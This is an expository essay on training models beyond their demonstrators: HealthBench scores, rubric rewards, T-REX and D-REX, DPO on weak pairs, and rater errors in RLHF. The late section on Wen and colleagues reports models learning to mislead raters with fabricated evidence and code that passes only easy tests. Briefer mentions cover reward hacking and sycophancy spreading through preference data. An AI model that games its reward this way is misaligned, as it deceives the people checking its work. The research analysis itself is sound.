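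How much easier people find it to judge a text than to write one depends on what they are judging. A reader can see that one poem is better than another, or that an explanation skips a step. But someone who doesn't know whether a drug is safe in pregnancy can't tell which of two confident answers is right, because judging them takes the same knowledge as writing one.

### Physicians and HealthBench

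Medicine is therefore a demanding test, because good answers require both expert knowledge and clear writing. OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark for health conversations, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes its design. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations, some generated by models and some written by people trying to expose models' weaknesses. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the grading rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a number of points. There are 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

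OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the questions, either unaided or by improving a model's answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians who worked unaided scored lowest, while those who edited answers from September 2024 models improved them. OpenAI found that physicians' editing no longer raised the score when the answers came from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Model scores had risen from 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.60 for o3.

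The editing test is more relevant to training. If physicians' edits don't raise an answer's rubric score, a model that learns to imitate the edited answers has little to gain on that score. Yet o3 was still missing 40% of the available points. The physicians who wrote the rubrics had listed requirements that other physicians, working as editors, did not add. Listing what an answer needs may be easier than writing the answer, or the two groups may have disagreed about what makes a good answer.

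HealthBench shows how good physicians' answers would be as demonstrations, but it did not test what happens when a model is trained on them, so it doesn't directly measure a demonstrator ceiling. It also uses the physicians' average score for comparison. The best physician, or a group that pooled its answers, might have done better.

### Whether the test is fair to physicians

OpenAI points out that physicians do not normally write chat-style replies, and a rubric can make this a serious handicap. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a training set built for the paper, with rubrics written by GPT-4o. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A physician who replied "about 150 mEq, then recheck" would give the recommended dose but earn only 5 of the 22 available points. The other 17 are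 for stating the formula, showing the arithmetic, explaining why a partial correction is safer, using the patient's data and interpreting one of the test results. Chatbots tend to include all of these, though a colleague might not want any of them.

The editing test partly addresses this objection, because the editors started from a full chat-style reply. They could have kept its format and corrected only the medical errors.

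Another objection is that the rubrics may not be a sound standard. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, argues that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria with no formal link to medical evidence, so a high score may not mean that an answer follows authoritative guidelines. Physicians also disagree about whether answers meet the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had judged the same answer against the same criterion, and found disagreement in 22.5%. Consistent differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Disagreement was concentrated on borderline answers. Missing context in a question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect.

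Disagreements of this kind come mostly from independent errors, so they are unlikely to explain why physicians as a group scored below the models across thousands of criteria. Errors that most physicians share would not show up as disagreement.

Using a model as grader is a smaller problem than it may seem. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, scored slightly higher than the physicians on a measure of agreement (0.698 against 0.672). But scores from different graders are not comparable. With the new grader, one OpenAI model scored 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench and higher on others. OpenAI avoided this problem by using GPT-4.1 to grade both physicians and models, but GPT-4.1 may have favoured writing like its own, and some of the answers it graded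 were its own.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's 2026 follow-up, HealthBench Professional, addresses some of these objections. It has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work, such as a consultation, a document or a research question. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that its scoring adjusts for answer length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians this time had unlimited time and web access.

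| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

About a third of the conversations came from physicians who were trying to make models fail, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest ones. This probably lowered the models' scores more than the physicians'. On the other hand, OpenAI built both the test and the highest-scoring system.

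The smaller gaps in the table could depend on how the physicians worded the rubrics. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split criteria that bundled several requirements. For example, a criterion that gave full points for "at least one of" three things became three criteria, each worth a third of the points. Splitting every bundle lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, but did not change the models' ranking. Dixit and Hosseini did not regrade the physicians' answers. If those answers gained or lost a few points relative to the models', the 4.4-point lead of the ordinary GPT-5.4 could shrink or grow considerably. The 15.3-point lead of the clinicians' version is too large to explain this way.

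Trials outside OpenAI have had mixed results on what physicians add. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* summarises two. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, access to a language model did not improve physicians' performance, and the model working alone beat them by 16%. In a trial on complex heart cases, specialists who did not know the source preferred assessments made with an AI system's help 46.7% of the time and those of unaided cardiologists 32.7% of the time. Physicians can evidently benefit from a model's help in some settings, but the summary of the heart trial doesn't include results for the system alone, so it doesn't show whether the system benefited from physicians' help.

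### Rubrics as a training reward

A developer can also use rubrics to train a model, which draws on experts' knowledge without asking it to copy their answers. Gunjal and colleagues turn a rubric into a reward between 0 and 1:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if a judge model classifies answer y to question x as meeting the criterion and 0 otherwise. If there is only one criterion and a program can check it, this becomes a verifiable reward. In a variant that usually worked better, the judge model takes the whole rubric as input and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

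Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with demonstrations by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| A judge's score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A judge's score, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
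| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The expert answers were far more useful as a standard for judging than as text to copy. The model scored 20.4% when it imitated them, 31.7% when a judge compared its own attempts with them, and 35.9% when another model turned them into rubrics. The 1.1-point gap between model-written and physician-written rubrics is probably too small to matter, since what appears to be the same set-up scored 37.2% in another test.

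Training with rubrics had two advantages over imitation in this comparison. HealthBench grades by rubric, so the training used the same kind of grading as the test. The methods that used a judge also drew on the knowledge of a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used again to grade the results. However, GPT-4o-mini raised the score to only 23.9% when it judged without a rubric, so the judge's knowledge alone does not explain most of the gain.

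Later work suggests that physicians can still improve rubrics, even where they no longer improve answers. In *ClinAlign* (2026), models trained on physician-edited rubrics outperformed models trained on the automatically written drafts, with some of the largest gains on HealthBench. Physicians may not need to write a new rubric for every question. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that training on relevant criteria chosen from a reusable list was competitive with training on HealthBench's own rubrics.

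Rubric training can level off too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes medical training runs in which HealthBench scores rose and then stopped improving. Missing criteria may be one limit, because a model gets no reward for making a point that the rubric doesn't cover. Dixit and Hosseini had five language models look for missing criteria in HealthBench Professional, and the majority found one in 89.1% of the conversations. The five often disagreed about flaws, so the exact figure is doubtful. But a model trained on an incomplete rubric can outscore the physicians who wrote it without ever learning the points they left out.

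## Learning from pairs in which both examples are poor

When Meta's reward model picked the best of several answers, the model being trained learned to copy an answer that already existed. A model that learns from a ranking can surpass the best example in the set, even if all the examples are poor, because the difference between a better example and a worse one suggests a direction in which the model can keep improving.

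### Rewards from ranked failures

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method of this kind called T-REX. It starts from a few recordings of poor play, ranked from worst to best, and has three steps:

1. Cut short clips from pairs of recordings. The clip from the higher-ranked recording counts as the better one.
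2. Train a network to give every state of the game a reward r(s), so that the better clip has the higher total.
3. Train a new player by reinforcement learning to collect as much of this reward as it can.

The second step uses the same loss as reward models for summaries, but with a clip's total reward replacing the single score. Nothing in the third step trains the player to resemble the recordings.

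T-REX requires someone to rank the recordings. Later that year, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed that requirement with D-REX, which they introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. D-REX first trains an ordinary imitation policy on unranked demonstrations. It then records the policy at several noise levels, each replacing a different share of its actions with random ones, and ranks the less noisy recordings higher. Finally, it applies T-REX to the ranked recordings.

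In both papers, the demonstrators were partly trained programs playing Atari video games. The methods received different demonstrations, so the table shows each method's score beside that of its best demonstration.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
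| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven games out of eight, and D-REX in six out of seven. The imitation policies in the D-REX tests mostly scored close to the average demonstration.

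The methods also worked on some simulated robots. With T-REX, a one-legged hopper learned to travel 15.1 units from demonstrations that covered 3.7 at best. It traveled 15.9 when trained on the true reward. D-REX raised a running robot's score from 188 to 973. But T-REX did poorly on a four-legged robot, which traveled only 7.3 units after training on a demonstration that covered 54.6. The learned reward tracked the true one poorly in that case.

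The Atari scores are somewhat inflated because both papers trained three players per game and reported the best one, chosen by its true score. A developer without a true score could not have made that choice.

T-REX also learned from recordings of human novices, 12 for each of five games, ranked by true score. In three games it scored far higher than the best recording: 6,869 against 875 on Q*bert, 1,092 against 470 on Space Invaders, and 20,000 against 4,210 on Video Pinball. It did worse than the novices on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which require a player to navigate mazes and balance several objectives.

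### Whether the trend continues

Suppose tasters rank three soups containing 2, 4 and 6 grams of salt, and prefer the saltiest. The ranking fits the rule that more salt is always better just as well as the rule that 8 grams is best. Both rules favor more than 6 grams, so both improve on the best soup tasted, but the first also wrongly rates a soup with 50 grams above one with 8.

T-REX and D-REX both assume that whatever distinguished the better recordings will also distinguish play that is better than any of them. This assumption failed in Pong, where the T-REX reward came to favour long games, in which neither side wins or loses by much. On Q*bert, D-REX found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so its huge score is little evidence of skill.

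Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which the D-REX player is certain to beat the average demonstration. Let ε be the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes each step's reward count slightly less than the one before. The condition is

best possible return − average return of the demonstrations > e + 2ε/(1 − γ)

where e measures how much the states that the trained player visits differ from those that the best possible player visits. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. A reward error of 0.01 then requires demonstrations that fall short of the best return by more than 2 points, and an error of 0.1 requires a shortfall of more than 20. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, provided that their recordings still teach an accurate reward.

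D-REX also assumes that more noise means worse performance. This held almost perfectly on the games and robots that Brown and colleagues tested, but *Imitating the Imperfect* argues that it may not hold in more complex settings. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, likewise object that the noise level does not translate directly into a ranking of individual recordings.

Automatic ranking also favours a demonstrator's consistent mistakes. If the demonstrator always takes a needless detour, the least noisy copies take it most often, and the learned reward will probably favour detours. Human rankings avoid this if some of the recordings lack the detour, but they provide no information about it if every recording contains it.

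Rankings also don't help when demonstrators are equally good at different things, like the lawyer and the doctor who each scored 70%. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* and prove that a T-REX-style estimate can keep a fixed error on data from which their method recovers a nearly correct reward. Their method needs an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best, which a developer may not know.

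### Direct preference optimisation

Experiments on poor pairs of text mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the formula for the ideal model under a drift penalty, π* ∝ π₀ exp(r/β). They solve that formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on x

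They then put this expression into the reward model's loss. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt x, so the last term cancels. What remains contains only the model in training, π, and its starting point, π₀:

L(π) = E[ −ln σ( β ln[ π(better | x)/π₀(better | x) ] − β ln[ π(worse | x)/π₀(worse | x) ] ) ]

At the start, π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero, and the loss on every pair is ln 2, or 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the better output and lowers that of the worse one, with most weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Imitation training on the better outputs would only raise their log-probability. Lowering the worse output's probability matters because that probability is redistributed, possibly to outputs better than either one in the pair. The loss doesn't measure whether the better output is good, and it can fall even when both outputs become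 less likely, as long as the worse one's log-probability falls faster.

### The same weak answers, imitated and compared

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models on the same pairs of weak answers, either by imitation of the better answer in each pair or by DPO on both answers. They took the pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of paired answers written by language models, and removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

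| Student | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitation lowered both students' scores towards those of their weaker demonstrators. The larger model's score fell most on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 78.2 to 59.9. After DPO it scored 81.1. The average gains from DPO are small, but they came from answers that had lowered the same model's average score by 7.8 points when it imitated them.

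A second experiment produced larger gains. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished imitation training and averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Geng and colleagues generated pairs with two small models from the same family and always marked the larger model's answer as better, without comparing the answers. GPT-4o's preferences matched these labels on 80.5% of pairs.

| Source of the better answers, and its score | Source of the worse answers, and its score | Student after DPO |
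|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 45.8 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 55.5 | Llama-3.2-1B, 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 57.5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 45.8 | 63.4 |

Tülu's own preference data, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, had raised the same student to 63.0.

Ordinary learning from a better model can explain some of the average gain. On MATH, for example, the student rose from 31.2 to 42.6, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.1. The gain on AlpacaEval 2, which tests answers to open-ended requests, is harder to explain as imitation, because the student rose from 12.2 to 36.1 while Qwen2.5-3B scored only 17.8. The result in the first row of the table is also hard to explain as imitation, since the model that supplied the better answers scored 11.4 points below the student.

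*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found the same contrast when training a model to reason. Further imitation of Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the model worse, which the report takes as a sign that the model had little left to learn from imitation. The same reasoning improved the model when it was paired with even worse attempts.

Geng and colleagues ran a deliberately trivial test in which the "quality" of an answer was its number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer. It averaged 4.4 after training to imitate answers with three headings, but 81.1 after DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, because it had learned to turn almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1. The preference for three headings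 over two taught the model that more is better, but the pairs included no example of too many.

### How shared errors cancel

Geng and colleagues analyse a simple yes/no classifier to explain why the difference between two weak sources can help. One can picture each classifier as an arrow whose accuracy depends only on its angle from the true arrow, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°. The student learns from two teachers, and each update moves it towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's.

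When both teachers give the same label, right or wrong, the two moves cancel exactly. Only inputs on which they disagree affect the student. If both teachers' arrows have length one, the student's arrow moves on average in the direction

better teacher's arrow − worse teacher's arrow

In the following example, the first coordinate of each arrow points towards the truth and the second towards one particular error. Percentages are accuracies. The student takes a single step equal to the difference.

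| | Better teacher | Worse teacher | Difference | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers err in the same direction | (0.6, 0.8), 70% | (0.28, 0.96), 59% | (0.32, −0.16) | (0.8, 0.6), 80% | (1.12, 0.44), 88% |
| Teachers err in opposite directions | (0.6, 0.8), 70% | (0.28, −0.96), 59% | (0.32, 1.76) | (0.8, 0.6), 80% | (1.12, 2.36), 64% |

In the first row, most of the teachers' common error cancels, and the student surpasses both of them by a wider margin. In the second row, the teachers are as accurate as before, but subtracting the worse one adds to the error that the student already shares with the better one. Training for too long can also reduce accuracy. The first student would reach 100% after 3.75 steps of this size, then decline towards 85% as the remaining error in the difference came to dominate.

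Geng and colleagues prove that harmful cases are rare if the classifier has many dimensions and the teachers' errors point in random directions, because random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. With an 80% accurate student and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help when the classifier has more than 2,000 dimensions. This randomness assumption is optimistic for language models, whose errors overlap considerably, and for people who share misconceptions.

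Training on pairs does not correct an error that cancels out between the two answers. Suppose a developer pairs the demonstrators' answers in the worked example with answers from a worse source, always marks the demonstrators' answer as better, and trains with DPO. On ordinary questions, demonstrators are right 85% of the time, so training pushes the student towards the truth if the other source is right less often than that. On the misconception questions, demonstrators are right only 35% of the time, and the result depends on how often the other source is right on those questions.

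| Worse source right on misconception questions | Right answer preferred, when the two answers differ | Student moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | The truth |
| 35% | 50% | Neither |
| 50% | 35% | The misconception |

The last row could describe a source that guesses at random. This source is much worse than the demonstrators overall, but it doesn't share their false belief, so training a model to prefer their answers to random guesses teaches the model that belief.

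### Pairs that taught the wrong thing

Geng and colleagues made 21 sets of pairs from seven sizes of Qwen2.5, and gains generally grew with the difference in quality, levelling off at about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. But training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. During this training, the student became less likely to produce either answer in a pair. They suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student is then learning to avoid good answers.

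A model can also be better than another on average but worse in one respect. Qwen2.5-3B resists attempts to trick it into unsafe answers less well than Qwen2.5-1.5B, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. After Tülu was trained to prefer the larger model's responses, its score on the same tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The larger model's weaker resistance may explain part of this drop, but it can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.2-3B is more resistant than Llama-3.2-1B, and training Tülu to prefer its responses still lowered the score to 82.0. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user can spread through preference pairs even when the data are neutral.

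Model size is a rough guide to which answer is better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that size stops tracking quality when the pairs mix several model families. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), both answers were wrong in most pairs. When exactly one was correct, the larger model had written it about 87% of the time on search tasks but only two thirds of the time on reasoning tasks. Pairs from one family of search models did not improve a stronger student at all. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the average gap between two sources from the gap within each pair, because the gap can vary greatly among pairs from the same sources.

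### Demonstrators limited by their controls

The demonstrators discussed so far could have done better with more skill. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied competent people who were limited by their controls. The demonstrators steered a simulated robot arm with a game controller that moved it along one axis at a time, although the arm can move along all axes at once. Picking up a cube therefore took several straight movements. On a real arm, Li and colleagues' policy finished in 11 seconds, ten times faster than imitation. An earlier version of the paper (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gave the times as 12 seconds for the policy and 100 seconds for imitation.

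The method learns how close each state is to the goal and ignores the person's actions. A demonstrated state k steps before the end gets the value δᵏ, where δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.95, a state ten steps from the end has a value of 0.60 and one a hundred steps away has a value of 0.006. The robot's reward for a move is the resulting increase in value. Since later rewards count for less, reinforcement learning favours routes that reach the goal sooner.

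Earlier versions of this idea gave low values to any state outside the demonstrations, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead fill in the missing values from the robot's own attempts. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 30 steps from the goal, and eight steps later reaches a state that the network estimates with high confidence to be 10 steps from the goal. The method then treats the states in between as 27.5, 25, 22.5 steps away, and so on. It introduces these estimates gradually, because in one test the robot failed to learn the task when training used them fully from the start.

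A simulated grid shows why correcting the labels could not have found such a policy. The demonstrator could move in only four directions and took the shortest route those moves allowed, which was 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally, which allowed a 24-step route. The method averaged 25.2 steps, and none of the imitation methods beat 32.

The demonstrator's error rate was zero when judged by the moves the controls allowed. The average demonstrator, the best one and a majority vote would all have taken 32 steps. Many of the labels were wrong when judged by the moves the robot could make, but a transition matrix for them would have no inverse, because it would have eight rows, one for each possible best move, and only four columns with any entries above zero. A recorded "right" could stand for "right" or for a diagonal, and no amount of data could show which. Even if a developer relabelled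 every recorded move by hand, the labels would cover only squares on the demonstrated route, and the robot would leave that route with its first diagonal move.

Rankings would not have helped much either, because the joystick makes every recording slow in the same way. Li and colleagues' reason is instead that T-REX and D-REX assume the data already contain near-optimal behaviour, which seems wrong, since T-REX scored almost seven times its best demonstration on Breakout. But they did find that a successor to D-REX, which also learns from added noise, could not learn a successful policy from restricted demonstrations in a simulated pushing task.

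The size of the improvement varied. In a simulated maze, the restricted demonstrator averaged 264 steps and the new method averaged 103, but the earlier progress reward, without the filled-in values, had already brought the average down to 113. The real arm performed only one simple task, lifting a cube that started in one of three positions.

The approach needs a definite goal state and penalizes only the time taken to reach it. Someone steering a robot arm that carries a full glass of water may move slowly because the controls are awkward or to avoid spilling the water. The learned reward would not distinguish between these reasons, so a robot trained on it could move too fast and spill the water.

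## When the people comparing are wrong

Training on comparisons can make a model better than the people who wrote its demonstrations, but the model is then limited by how well raters judge its outputs. Training rewards whatever leads raters to choose an output. If they can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the model can learn to be more convincing without becoming more accurate.

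### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect on two tasks with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training a model against a reward that stands in for people's judgments.

For the reading task, Llama-2-7B answered questions from the QuALITY data set about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. For the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python solutions to algorithmic puzzles from the APPS data set. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, and problems had 34 tests on average.

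Both models learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning twice. They trained one run's reward model on people's ratings of such arguments and the other's on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that raters usually tried a program on two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests.

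People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests of their own. They earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
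|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general comparisons | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of these runs. On the reading task, acceptance of wrong answers rose much more than overall approval, so raters probably approved a smaller share of the right answers. An "unsure" verdict counted as a rejection, which helps explain how the error rate could reach 58.5% on a choice between two answers.

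The raters were still careful. They spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading them and relied on their own tests. One incorrect program from the later model passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and the rater easily found its mistake. On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the later version's evidence was more relevant and included convincing statistics.

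As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up explain much of this result. On the reading task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough of the story to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. Because the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models had no text to check it against, training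 could improve little except how the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the run with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the gain.

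The critique also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, with a reply from the original researchers. The researchers say that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power, and that a reward model without the story simulates raters who have no time to read it. But the raters in their study could search the story for three minutes. And cutting the model's input only removes information needed to determine the answer, which does not simulate any weakness in raters.

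The replication covers only one of the three runs, and no people rated the new answers, so a model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong. On the programming task, the code cut short only about a third of the problems, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that training can make wrong outputs harder to catch, although its reward came from two easy tests rather than people's comparisons.

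These percentages can't be applied to current models. The original models had seven billion parameters, and Llama 2 could read at most 4,096 tokens, less than an average QuALITY passage. Current models can easily read a short story, so they could earn approval on this task by answering correctly. The danger remains on work that raters can't check in the time they have. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in production systems trained on users' reactions.

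### Errors that raters share

Wen and colleagues' figures suggest that their programming raters shared many of their errors. Two raters' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, while a rater's verdict and the program's actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49.

If the raters had erred independently, only the programs' correctness would have linked their verdicts, and the correlation between two raters' verdicts would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They agreed far more than that, so they must also have been responding to something else in the programs. A likely candidate is whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts. Because the raters tended to make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them would have kept many of those mistakes.

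Noisy-label theory applies to comparisons because a comparison is a label with two possible values, "A is better" and "B is better". But training a model on comparisons keeps changing the outputs that people judge, whereas training an image classifier leaves the photographs unchanged. If raters consistently overrate some kind of output, training produces more of it, and the raters' error rate rises.

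In the programming run, the error rate rose from 31.3% before training to 45.7% afterwards. If all these errors had been random flips, the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² from classifier theory would multiply the data needed by 7 before training and by 135 afterwards. A developer who measured the error rate only at the start would badly underestimate the problem. Meta collected new comparisons every week for Llama 2-Chat, which keeps the reward model up to date with raters' choices but doesn't correct their errors.

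### A loss for flipped comparisons

Random flips are easier to correct. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted the unbiased loss of Natarajan and colleagues to direct preference optimisation (DPO). They assume that each comparison has the same probability e of being the wrong way round, whatever the two outputs are. Write ℓ(A > B) for the ordinary DPO loss when the data record A as better, and ℓ(B > A) for the loss under the reverse order. The robust loss for a recorded preference for A is

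ℓ′(A > B) = [ (1 − e) ℓ(A > B) − e ℓ(B > A) ] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, suppose that A really is better. The data record "A > B" with probability 1 − e and "B > A" with probability e, so the average robust loss is

(1 − e) ℓ′(A > B) + e ℓ′(B > A) = [ (1 − e)² − e² ] ℓ(A > B) / (1 − 2e)

The ℓ(B > A) terms cancel because one record contributes −e(1 − e) and the other contributes +e(1 − e). The coefficients of ℓ(A > B) add up to (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e, so dividing by 1 − 2e leaves ℓ(A > B), the ordinary loss on the correct order.

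At e = 0.2, the robust loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded order minus 0.33 times the loss for the reverse order. Suppose A is better and the model gives that order a probability of 0.9.

| Loss | Recorded correctly (80% of the time) | Recorded the wrong way round (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.545 |
| Robust | −0.627 | 3.035 | 0.105 |

On average, the robust loss matches the ordinary loss on a correct record. As with classifiers, the model can therefore no longer reduce its loss by lowering its confidence to the share of records that favour A.

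The robust loss adds e/(1 − 2e), or one third at e = 0.2, to the weight of every DPO update towards a recorded winner. It does not identify which records are wrong, so it strengthens the updates from those too and relies on the right records outnumbering them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs without flips, the same factor as for classifiers.

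An earlier remedy, conservative DPO, adds e times the loss for the reverse order instead of subtracting it. This reduces overfitting to wrong records by making the model less confident in every comparison. However, the model still doesn't recover the preference it would have learned from error-free records.

### When most raters prefer the wrong answer

At e = 0.5, the robust loss divides by zero. Above 0.5, the formula would still be correct if the developer knew e, but the developer can't work out e from the comparisons, just as no one could tell from labels alone that most labellers had swapped cats and dogs. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues therefore assume that e is below 0.5.

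If that assumption is false for some kind of question, the correction makes matters worse. Suppose that raters in the worked example choose the right answer to a misconception question 45% of the time, and the developer corrects for e = 0.2. The model then learns as if only (0.45 − 0.2)/0.6, or 42%, of raters had chosen it. A weak drift penalty magnifies this small change. With β = 0.05, the model's chance of giving the right answer falls to 0.06%, compared with about 1% without the correction.

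As with labels, the developer would not notice the problem from the overall error rate, because raters could be right on almost every ordinary question even if most of them preferred the misconception.

### Tests of robust training

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their loss on artificial errors. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which they had reversed at random. A separate model scored how positive the results were. The robust loss reached an average of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO with no reversed comparisons. With 40% reversed, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Using the correction to train a reward model raised the score after reinforcement learning from 0.78 to 0.94.

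The gain was smaller on real comparisons of chatbot replies, where nobody knew the error rate. With GPT-4 as judge, the robust loss raised Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2% over the starting model's, and ordinary DPO raised it by 45.8%. Loss correction for image classifiers had also helped much less with real errors than with artificial ones.

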